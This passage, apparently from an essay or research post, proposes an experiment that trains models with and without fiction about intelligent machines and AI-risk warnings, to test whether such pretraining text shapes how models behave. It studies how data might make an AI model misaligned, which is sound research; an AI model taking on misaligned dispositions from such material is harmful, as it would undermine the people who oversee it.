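A proper test would train two models on the same text, but remove fiction about intelligent machines, and discussion of that fiction, from one model's data. Both models would still train on news, research papers and warnings about AI. They would then go through the same thorough post-training and be tested on realistic tasks as well as two-answer questions. A third model could be trained without the warnings but with the fiction. Separating fiction from warnings would take some care, since Yudkowsky's essays discuss *The Terminator*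 and film reviews discuss the dangers of AI. Cost is less of an obstacle, at least for small models, since Tice and colleagues put theirs at about 35,000 dollars each.
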